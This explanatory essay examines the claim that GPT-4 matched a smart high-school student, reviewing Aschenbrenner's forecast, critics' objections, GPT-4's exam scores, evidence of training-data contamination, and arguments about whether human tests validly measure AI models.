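# Does GPT-4 match a smart high-school student, and why do benchmark scores not carry over to real tasks?

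## Who said GPT-4 was like a smart high-school student, and what did they mean?

GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it produces an answer by doing this repeatedly. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question instead of only continuing the text. GPT-4 could write essays and computer code, solve many math problems, and do well on the exams American students take at the end of school.

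In June 2024, two people, one working at OpenAI and one who had recently left, said GPT-4 was at the level of a smart high-school student. They were using the stages of growing up as a scale, which is more familiar to most people than benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. MMLU, for example, is a large set of multiple-choice questions ranging from elementary to advanced professional level. A score of 90 per cent on it means little to someone who has never seen the questions.

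### Aschenbrenner's ladder

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the longer version in *Situational Awareness*, a manuscript of about 165 pages on where AI would go in the following decade. He compared three OpenAI models to children of increasing age. GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3, from 2020, was an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 was a smart high schooler.

Aschenbrenner ranked GPT-2 lowest because its abilities were limited. It could sometimes write a few plausible sentences or answer a simple factual question, and it once produced a half-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes. But it had trouble counting to five, and its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 stayed coherent over several paragraphs, corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and learned simple tasks from a few examples. Companies began to use it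 for marketing copy. GPT-4 wrote fairly sophisticated code and debugged it over several rounds, discussed complicated subjects intelligently, worked through hard problems from high-school math competitions, and outscored the vast majority of high schoolers on tests such as the SAT. Aschenbrenner also said he used it every day for coding and revising drafts.

Most of his evidence comes from matching what impressed people about each model at the time to the age at which a child would impress in the same way. The comparisons therefore reflect each model's best work and take little account of how often it failed. One of the GPT-2 samples he reproduced, for example, was the best of ten tries. A teacher who calls a student smart is usually thinking of the student's ordinary work as well as the best. The test scores are stronger evidence because the model answered questions that people also answer,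 so the GPT-4 comparison has better support than the two for earlier models.

Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" and the analogy "highly imperfect". He granted that GPT-4 was far ahead of smart high schoolers on some tasks and unable to do others. But he wrote that "the raw intelligence is (mostly) there", and he attributed most of the failures to obvious handicaps, such as having no long-term memory or time to think before answering. He used the word "unhobbling" for changes that remove such handicaps and let a model use abilities it already has.

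### From the ladder to a forecast for 2027

Aschenbrenner begins his argument about dates with the ladder. He counted how much more computation went into each model in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For the raw computation, he used estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. These estimates are measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

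| Model | Year | Rung | Estimated training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Preschooler | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Elementary schooler | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Smart high schooler | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

On these figures, GPT-4 took between 2,000 and 10,000 times as much raw computation as GPT-2. He estimated that better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, added another one to two orders of magnitude. He called the combination effective compute and estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, which is a factor of 100,000.

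Aschenbrenner reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude had taken the models from preschool level to the upper end of high school, five more should take them about as far again, to the level of people with doctorates or experts in a field. Combined with unhobbling, this would produce an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act, check the result and act again. He imagined it joining a company like a remote employee and working alone for weeks. He concluded that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

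He also put the argument as a joke about a child who grows up at three times the normal speed. The implied arithmetic is that a preschooler takes about twelve years to finish high school, and the models made the equivalent progress in four. Four more years at that speed would add another twelve, so the high-school graduate would be about thirty and might well have a doctorate.

Aschenbrenner uses the high-school comparison twice, as the starting point for the next jump in ability and as one end of the past jump he uses to estimate the next one's size. If GPT-4 was below that level, the next jump starts lower and is also smaller, so the predicted level falls by more than the correction to GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner allowed for large errors, but he looked for them elsewhere. He thought training data might run out, the long trends might break, or unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "expert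 chatbots" instead of the coworkers he expected.

### Murati's version

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made nearly the same comparison at Dartmouth College on 8 June 2024, four days after the manuscript came out. Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, quoted her as saying that systems like GPT-3 were "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and systems like GPT-4 "more like smart high-schooler intelligence". She expected the intelligence of a Ph.D. in the next couple of years, and when the interviewer pressed her for a date, she said a year and a half.

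She claimed doctoral intelligence only "for specific tasks", and said that existing systems were already at human level in some tasks but not in many others. An article in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, objected that the phrase apparently meant only a higher score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. The description fits GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Aschenbrenner had also named as one of the hardest remaining benchmarks. Both claims used a test score to compare a model to a kind of person.

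Both speakers compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, but one compared GPT-3 to a toddler and the other to a schoolchild several years older. Neither gave a rule for assigning these levels, so nobody could say which was right about GPT-3. For the same reason, their agreement about GPT-4 is weak evidence that the comparison is accurate. Since both had worked at OpenAI, it may reflect a way of talking that was common there.

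### The objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that larger models alone will lead to general intelligence, rejected the comparison in *AGI by 2027?* (2024), his reply the day after the manuscript appeared. He wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, and "very few reliably". He would not hire it, even with a robot body, for most jobs students commonly get, such as lifeguarding or working in restaurants and grocery stores. He said it could write average term papers because it had learned from a massive number of examples, but he did not think this made it equal to students "in their capacity to deal with the real world".

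Two months later, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an essay for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) examined the argument's assumptions and listed the high-school claim as the first "leap of faith". He too judged models by the work they could do. At that time they could not drive, do accurate arithmetic on long numbers, or handle customers for a car dealership without a public embarrassment. He argued that if they had really been as smart as high schoolers, they would already have been doing a much larger share of such jobs on their own.

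How much these examples prove depends on which claim they are meant to refute. A lifeguard is a weak counterexample to the forecast, because Aschenbrenner was predicting the automation of remote work and had said that robotics might take longer. It is a fair counterexample to the sentence about high-school students, since they have bodies and do hold such jobs. Kannegieter's inference from the small number of jobs that models held is also open to question, because the models may have lacked context rather than intelligence. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago, has not yet read any company documents, and is therefore of little use.

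Marcus's other examples are harder to set aside, because they involve work that can be done at a desk. Smart high schoolers enter science fairs with their own ideas, and some design and build an original computer system single-handed. As far as he knew, GPT-4 did nothing of the kind on its own. Such projects take weeks or months. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for some hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of a person's work. He put several months of work at millions of tokens, four orders of magnitude more. By his own estimates, then, GPT-4 as released was nowhere near a student at carrying out a long plan, whatever its exam scores. Aschenbrenner thought a fairly small change in training might close the gap. Marcus counted planning, reasoning and the models' tendency to make things up among the unsolved problems that more computation would not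 necessarily solve.

Kannegieter also objected to placing people and models on one axis, because their abilities are combined differently. A model can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical student cannot. But models had also invented court cases for a legal brief and recommended glue for thickening pizza sauce, mistakes the same student would almost certainly not make. A single level such as "eleventh grade" is informative for people because someone who can do the hard things can nearly always do the easy ones. A model's abilities don't go together in the same way, so its level is an average that gives a poor idea of what it will get wrong.

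Marcus also criticized the manuscript's chart, which has effective compute on the left axis and stages of schooling on the right. He called the numbers and the relation between the two scales "arbitrary, verging on make-believe". This is the most damaging objection, because the forecast depends on the size of the steps between school stages as well as their order. Nearly everyone would agree that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was more capable than the last. But to predict another jump of the same size, one must know how large the step from preschool to high school is, and whether the step from high school to a doctorate equals it. Nobody had measured either. Without the school labels, Aschenbrenner could still predict from benchmark trends that models would keep improving, but he would lose his reason for thinking that they would be able to do a researcher's job by 2027.

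### Three claims in one sentence

Much of this dispute comes from the fact that "GPT-4 is like a smart high-school student" can mean three things.

The comparison can mean that GPT-4 outscores most students on tests. Aschenbrenner said this explicitly, and neither critic disputed it much. We can settle it with score tables once we know how GPT-4 was tested and which students its scores were compared with.

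The comparison can also mean that GPT-4 can do what a smart student can do. Most readers will understand it this way, and Marcus and Kannegieter rejected this claim. To test it, someone has to give the model the kind of work that students do and see whether it can do it, because exams can't settle the question.

The label can also mean that GPT-4 could do what a smart student does if it had tools, a memory and enough time. The remark about raw intelligence suggests this reading, under which the label describes an improved version that did not yet exist rather than the product people were using in 2024. This reading risks making the claim impossible to refute, since one can blame any failure on a tool the model lacked. To be testable, the claim has to be about the same underlying model with better software around it. Aschenbrenner conceded that a full remote worker would probably need a somewhat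 better base model than GPT-4.

The two sides disagree about practical competence, meaning here the ability to get a real task done when the goal is loosely stated, the situation is new and nobody supplies the steps. An exam question has an exact goal and usually contains everything needed to answer it. A shop manager who tells a new sixteen-year-old employee to sort out the stockroom before the delivery comes gives neither an exact goal nor all the information needed, but still expects the job to be done.

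### What became of GPT-4

The name "GPT-4" covers more than one model because OpenAI kept updating it. According to Aschenbrenner, the version available by June 2024 solved 72 per cent of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, while the original had solved about half. He also used "GPT-4-level" for cheaper models of similar ability, some of them from other companies. In what follows, a GPT-4-level system is a language model with about the abilities of GPT-4 as released in March 2023, whoever made it.

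OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-4 in ChatGPT or through its standard API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, so an outside researcher who doubts an old result cannot simply run the test again. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, as Deccan Chronicle's *GPT-4 to Be Replaced by GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Says OpenAI* (2025) reported. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives 26 March 2026 as the API shutdown date for the March 2023 version and 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the suggested substitute for the latter. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirmed four days after the second date that OpenAI had switched off the old versions. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

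## How did GPT-4 score on high-school exams?

Nearly all the exam scores that people quote for GPT-4 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 more than thirty tests, including the bar exam and three levels of wine theory for sommeliers. The table below gives the main ones that high-school students take, plus Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests for all ages. The SAT is a college admission test. Advanced Placement (AP) exams follow college-level courses that high schools teach, with grades from 1 to 5. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 are math contests for students up to tenth and twelfth grade.

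| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 | about 93rd |
| SAT math | 700 of 800 | about 89th |
| AP art history, biology, environmental science, macroeconomics, microeconomics, psychology, statistics, US government, US history | 5 in each | at least 82nd to 91st, depending on subject |
| AP chemistry, physics 2, world history | 4 in each | between 65th and 88th |
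| AP calculus BC | 4 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English language | 2 | 14th to 44th |
| AP English literature | 2 | 8th to 22nd |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87 of 150 | 99th to 100th |
| AMC 10, 2022 | 30 of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| AMC 12, 2022 | 60 of 150 | 45th to 66th |
| Codeforces | rating of 392 | below 5th |

The AP percentiles are ranges because many students get the same grade. In art history, 14 per cent of students get a 5, so a 5 can mean anything from the 86th percentile up.

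A student with these SAT scores and nine 5s would have a good chance at many selective colleges. But it would be odd for the same student to score near the top in a national biology semifinal and near the bottom in a math contest for tenth-graders.

### How OpenAI gave the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the latest official past papers it could find, or on practice exams from commercial study books for 2022 and 2023. For most multiple-choice sections, it used two exams. Staff tried out prompts on one, then ran GPT-4 once on the other and kept that score.

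GPT-4's prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, helped it with the format by starting with several questions from a similar exam, each with a good explanation and the right answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question before giving the letter of its answer.

For free-response questions, GPT-4 received a simple instruction and had one attempt. If a question had a diagram, OpenAI described it in words, so GPT-4 did not have to read the diagram as a student would. For formal essays, the prompt also included a top-scoring sample from the GRE, an exam for graduate-school admission. One or two outside graders with relevant exam experience marked the essays, and OpenAI marked the other answers against the official rubrics.

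OpenAI converted raw marks into SAT and AP scores using charts and calculators from test-preparation websites, and took percentiles from published score distributions. The AMC had not yet published its 2022 distribution, so OpenAI estimated those percentiles from two 2021 exams. Such approximations could shift a borderline AP grade by one, but they can't explain the gap between GPT-4's 5 in biology and its 2 in English.

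High AP grades also allow for many mistakes, and even a 5 out of 5 can be far from a perfect score. GPT-4 got a 5 in environmental science with about 71 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. In calculus it got a 4 with 56 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right and half of the free-response marks. Students are graded the same way, so the comparison with them is fair.

### Five right answers out of twenty-five

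The AMC 10 result is worse than its percentile suggests. The contest has 25 questions with five choices each. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing. GPT-4 answered every question and got 5 right, so it scored 30 points.

Someone who guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of earning 6 points on each question, an average of 1.2 points. Over 25 questions that comes to 30 points, the same as GPT-4's score. A student who left every question blank would score higher, with 1.5 points per question and 37.5 in total.

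Some of this is due to the sample prompt that OpenAI published, which led GPT-4 to pick a letter every time, while students can skip questions they can't answer. If GPT-4 had skipped the 20 questions it got wrong, it would have scored 60. But the scoring rule also rewards students for knowing which questions to skip.

GPT-4 got 10 questions right on the AMC 12, the harder contest. A random guesser would do that well only about 2 times in 100, so GPT-4 was not just guessing there. Luck still matters a lot with so few questions. A version of GPT-4 without image input got 6 right on the AMC 10 and 8 on the AMC 12. Each version solved a little under a third of the problems across the two contests, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

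This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's statement that GPT-4 could work through hard problems from high-school math competitions. His evidence included its results on the MATH benchmark. OpenAI had included part of the MATH training set in GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, so GPT-4 had been trained on problems from the same series. It had no such training for the AMC.

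### Had GPT-4 already seen the questions?

GPT-4's training data included text from the public internet, where old exam papers and study guides are easy to find. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. A contaminated test may measure memory rather than ability.

OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data by matching text. It removed spaces and symbols from both, then picked three random 50-character stretches from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, it counted the question as seen. It then calculated a second score without the seen questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

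By this method, GPT-4's training data contained 7 per cent of the SAT math exam, 12 per cent of SAT reading and writing, and 73 per cent of AP US history. Leaving those questions out of the scoring changed most scores very little. The training data also contained 39 per cent of the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, and GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169 without those questions.

The two AP English exams had the highest share of questions that matched GPT-4's training data, at 79 and 92 per cent, and they were also the AP exams on which GPT-4 did worst. English exams reprint passages from published books, so some matches may mean only that the passage was in the training data. OpenAI compared only the text of the questions, not the answers.

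Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, called the check "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. It would miss an exam problem that appeared in the training data with the names and numbers changed. They pointed out that better methods existed, such as measuring how close two questions are in meaning, but admitted that there is no objective cutoff for when two questions are too close.

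Narayanan and Kapoor had stronger evidence from programming. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, and the programming-contest site Codeforces dates its problems. When the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on problems from the easiest category, it solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of an old problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one.

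In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with about 8,100 Codeforces problems. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Among later problems, the number of appearances made no difference.

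Roberts and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better on easier problems than on harder ones both before and after the cutoff, so it was not relying on memory alone. If it had only been reciting solutions, difficulty should have mattered much less. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming, it solved none of the roughly 70 problems from after the cutoff.

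GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, showed the same pattern. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on Java programming tasks fell from 52.0 per cent on tasks from before its training cutoff to 32.8 per cent on later ones. In Haskell and OCaml, which have much less public code to learn from, the rate was low before the cutoff and hardly changed after it.

All this makes it very likely that GPT-4 had memorized solutions to programming problems. We can't infer from that evidence how much memorization raised the SAT and AP scores, because nobody has found a way to split those exams cleanly by date. Memorization did not inflate the Codeforces rating in the table, because OpenAI used ten recent contests to calculate it. That is one reason the rating was so low.

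### Two economics professors

A better test is to give GPT-4 an exam that did not exist when its training ended. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, came close to doing this by accident. He had given an earlier version of ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labor economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Unimpressed, he publicly bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

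Three months later, a reader gave GPT-4 the same exam. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had posted the questions and his suggested answers online, so he first suspected that GPT-4 had learned from his blog. Friends who knew the field assured him that there was no new training data.

As a further check, Caplan tested GPT-4 again with a midterm from an entirely new course, for which he had written no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

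This is good evidence that GPT-4 could do well on a college exam without having seen the questions, but it comes from only one professor, who marked the answers himself and knew GPT-4 had written them. On the labor economics exam, GPT-4 did well when asked what particular economists had argued. It got 10 out of 10 for stating Paul Krugman's argument about jobs and productivity, and the same for a point Steven Landsburg had made about immigration. But it got 3 out of 10 when asked whether mechanics' wages would rise if the government began to license them and the quality of their work stayed the same. Wages would rise, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics. Caplan noted that GPT-4 had failed to apply basic supply and demand.

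Landsburg, who teaches economics at the University of Rochester, gave GPT-4 a much harder test. He published the results in The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), two days after Caplan's second test. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. One question asks, roughly, whether you should buy an apple sold by a monopolist or a pear sold by a competitive industry if both have the same price, you like them equally and you care about the good of society. GPT-4 chose the pear and explained that competitive markets are efficient. The right answer is the apple, because a monopolist charges more than its cost of production. At equal prices, the apple must therefore be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses less of society's resources.

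The score of 4 is less exact than it looks. Landsburg later added to *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that he had left a fact out of one question and made an arithmetic mistake in his own solution. He also gave no student marks for comparison. But Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reported that a year later Claude 3 Opus, then by many accounts the leading model, also failed badly on some of the same questions. The questions are not technically difficult, but the answer a textbook seems to suggest is almost always wrong.

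GPT-4 had probably not seen either professor's questions, and it got the top mark from one and almost nothing from the other. So leaked questions are unlikely to be the main reason for its good scores. Its scores seem to depend more on how closely the reasoning in a question follows textbooks, and most SAT and AP questions follow them closely.

### Better than whom?

A percentile depends on who else took the test. The best-known example is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 got 298 out of 400, which OpenAI reported was in the top 10 per cent of test-takers. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where that figure came from.

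The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. GPT-4's reported 90th percentile matches an old Illinois chart for people who took the exam in February. Most of them had already failed in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. When Martínez compared GPT-4's score of 298 with the scores of other groups, its percentile fell.

| Comparison group | Percentile on whole exam | Percentile on essay half |
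|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | about 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates based on assumptions about the spread of scores. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so* reported that the researchers who ran the original bar exam test rejected Martínez's conclusion. But whatever the exact figures, a group made up mostly of people who have failed once is the wrong one for judging how GPT-4 compares with lawyers.

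Martínez also questioned the essay marks. The original graders were lawyers, but they had no official rubric and reported no training in grading the bar exam. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland that had no known scores. He did not dispute that GPT-4 passed, since most states require only a score of 270.

He then ran the multiple-choice half again and got the same result, about 76 per cent correct. GPT-4 got 71 per cent when simply asked to answer the question, and almost 80 per cent when given a detailed prompt and worked examples. Among July test-takers, those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles. OpenAI's report also used prompts with worked examples for the school exams, so a person who just typed a question into ChatGPT in 2023 might have seen worse results than the reported percentiles suggest.

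GPT-4's percentiles on the school exams mostly understate how it would rank among all high-school students. AP students have usually taken the course, and biology semifinalists have already done well in an earlier round. The AMC attracts students who like math, so the 6th to 12th percentile there is also a little low, although GPT-4 still got only five of the 25 questions right.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried GPT models on some questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. GPT-4 answered 85 per cent of the reading questions and 84 per cent of the science questions correctly, both above the student average, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. In math, GPT-4 solved 40 per cent of the tasks, while students solved 51 per cent on average, according to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*.

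In March 2023, GPT-4 matched or beat about nine in ten test-takers on SAT math, but it did worse than the average 15-year-old on PISA math. PISA sets its math problems in everyday situations, often with a chart or diagram, which may have lowered GPT-4's score. The conflicting results make it hard to say how good GPT-4 was at math.

The average student is not a fixed standard either. In PISA 2025, average reading and math scores across OECD countries were the lowest on record (OECD, 2026). Reading scores had fallen by 28 points in ten years, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning.

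### Later models

Newer models have done far better at competition math than GPT-4 did on the AMC. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that few high-school students in the world could match.

Progress is harder to see on exams with essays. In TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026), a group of law professors gave their exams to GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. It got two A+ grades, one B+ and the rest in the A range, which was not noticeably better than o3, an OpenAI model they had tested the year before. The professors thought progress on legal tests might be levelling off, but grades this close to the top of the scale also leave little room to show improvement.

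o3 got its worst grade in administrative law, because the Supreme Court had overturned *Chevron*, a central precedent in the subject, after o3's training data ended. Exams rarely reveal mistakes caused by outdated training data.

Contamination has become harder to rule out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, notes that the training data of some leading models now run to the middle of 2026. Only questions written in the few months since then are sure to be new to those models. The review also cites evidence that models have memorized old tests. Given only the description of a bug, they named the faulty file up to 76 per cent of the time when the bug came from a popular programming benchmark, but at most 53 per cent of the time when it came from other software.

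GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on the SAT and most AP exams, and probably would have done so with fresh questions. It did not outscore most students on the AP English exams, contest math or PISA math. Aschenbrenner said that GPT-4 beat the "vast majority" of high schoolers on tests in general, which is right about the SAT but too strong for school exams as a whole.

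## What does an exam score tell us about a person, and what about a model?

Colleges ask applicants for SAT scores because they think the test measures the reading and math skills students need for further study, and because they expect students with higher scores to do better in college. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers intend it to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, such as college grades or job performance.

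Whether a test measures an ability is a separate question from whether it predicts performance. A student's home address may predict college grades fairly well, because rich districts tend to have better schools, but it doesn't measure ability. A good spelling test does measure spelling, but it doesn't help predict who will be a good lifeguard.

Predictive validity is easier to check. Researchers compare test scores with later results and express the match as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Construct validity takes longer to check because nobody can observe an ability directly. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI models, uses a definition that requires the ability to exist and differences in it to cause differences in the scores. Its example is working memory, which holds information while a person is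 using it. Cognitive scientists proposed working memory in 1974 and then spent decades testing whether it was separate from short-term memory.

Aschenbrenner cited GPT-4's exam results in calling it a smart high schooler. That comparison is valid only if the exams measure the same thing in GPT-4 as in students and the scores predict what GPT-4 can do outside the exams.

### How well do tests predict people's work?

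Psychologists who study hiring have long compared job performance with general cognitive ability, their name for whatever tests of reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic have in common. For years they relied on a correlation of 0.51 between the two, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues reexamined the twentieth-century evidence and estimated 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) found 0.22 in data from this century.

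Much of the disagreement is about a statistical correction. A company can only rate the people it hired. If it hired them partly for their test scores, the low scorers are missing, and the remaining scores are so close together that the test seems to predict very little. Researchers therefore raise the correlation between scores and ratings to estimate what it would have been among all applicants. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 2022 work had found unnoticed flaws in how earlier reviews made this correction. Critics reply that Sackett's team went too far by leaving the correction out, and that the team should also have accounted for the complexity of the jobs.

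If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3, we should expect someone at the 90th percentile on the test, about where GPT-4 landed on SAT math, to be at about the 65th percentile on the job. If scores follow a bell curve, this person's test score is 1.28 standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one of the average.) Multiplying 1.28 by 0.3 gives an expected job performance 0.38 standard deviations above average, and about 65 per cent of people fall below that point.

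| Correlation | Source | Expected job percentile for someone at the 90th on the test | Chance of being above average on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Schmidt and Hunter's review | 74th | 78% |
| 0.31 | Sackett's 2022 estimate | 65th | 66% |
| 0.22 | Data from this century | 61st | 61% |

Even on the highest estimate, more than one in five of these excellent test-takers would do worse at work than the average person, and on the two lower estimates, more than one in three would. An employer who hires thousands of people still gains from using the test, because small advantages add up, but the score is a poor guide to any particular person.

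Hough and Oswald's *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* describes Sackett's finding that methods tailored to a job usually predict performance in it better than general measures do. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, a professional society for psychologists who study work, reported that structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, may be the strongest predictor of all. So Marcus and Kannegieter had good precedent for asking which jobs GPT-4 could do instead of how it scored.

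### Why the human figure does not apply to GPT-4

Psychologists estimated these correlations on people, who have a great deal in common that no exam tests. We therefore can't use them to guess that GPT-4, with a score at the 90th percentile, would be a slightly above-average employee, as we could for a human applicant with the same score.

Suppose a job takes ten skills and an exam tests three of them. Every human applicant has the other seven well enough to get by. They can remember what the manager said yesterday, recognise a customer they have met, and notice that the floor is wet. Some of the differences in their job performance come from the three tested skills, so the exam predicts performance a little. An applicant who has the three tested skills but lacks four of the others would score just as high and be unable to do the job. Nobody could have seen this problem in the human data,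 because everyone in it had those four skills.

People also learn in similar ways. A student who gets a 5 in AP macroeconomics has usually read a textbook or two and worked through some problem sets. Doing well after so little practice is evidence that the student learns quickly, which is useful in any job. GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a 5 is much weaker evidence that it could learn something new.

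*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) made a related argument. Developers can see what kinds of problem an intelligence test contains, work out the solution themselves, and build it into a program, as one researcher did in the 1960s with ANALOGY. When the program passes, the result reflects the developer's intelligence. To avoid this, the paper argues that tests of general ability in AI should ignore accumulated knowledge and measure how well a system acquires new skills. This remedy also applies to GPT-4, although nobody wrote its answers into it by hand.

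Exam scores may still predict something about models. To find out, researchers would have to give an exam to many models, measure how well the same models do real work, and calculate a new correlation between the two. Each model would supply only one data point, so they would need a large sample, and Sühr and colleagues ask what would count as a representative one. They found about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of these were variants of a few originals, and new models arrive so quickly that any sample soon goes out of date.

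### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Before psychologists compare the test scores of two groups, they are supposed to check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people of equal ability are equally likely to get each score, whichever group they belong to. A math problem about baseball averages might fail this check for American and Indian students, because some Indian students would lose marks for not knowing the game.

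Let *X* be the score, *ξ* the ability and *g* the group. The test is invariant if F(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ*), where F gives the probability of each range of scores. This means that once we know someone's ability, learning their group does not change our prediction of their score.

Sühr and colleagues tried this kind of check on GPT-4 with a personality questionnaire. One item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In the usual model, an item's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait being measured. For people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the differences in their answers. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 per cent. The researchers had to drop 18 of the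 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

This is good evidence that the questionnaire does not measure GPT-4's personality, if it has one, but weak evidence about exams. The researchers treated a hundred runs of one model as if they were a hundred people, which they admit is open to dispute. Also, unlike a personality item, a calculus problem has a right answer, so a solution can be judged correct regardless of who wrote it.

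Their point that a model can easily match human scores by coincidence applies better to exams. On a five-point scale, people's average scores on the main personality traits fall near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. Questionnaires phrase some items in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything also scores near the middle and looks human. The researchers therefore want tests that a false theory would probably fail. The SAT is such a test for the claim that GPT-4 can answer SAT questions, since earlier models did much worse, but not for the claim that it has a student's general competence, because a model without that competence could also have scored well.

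Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI. They warn that results like the bar exam score encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. They give no evidence that the bar exam result had swayed those lawyers. Their argument does rule out inferring a human trait directly from a model's score. But their recommendation is stricter than that argument requires, since they grant elsewhere that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights.

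### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) challenge exam scores more directly in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first ask why exams work for people. An AP exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject, yet we are happy to conclude from it that a student understands the subject.

Their answer is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two is enough to reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who has understood the concept could answer all of them correctly, and a good exam contains many such sets.

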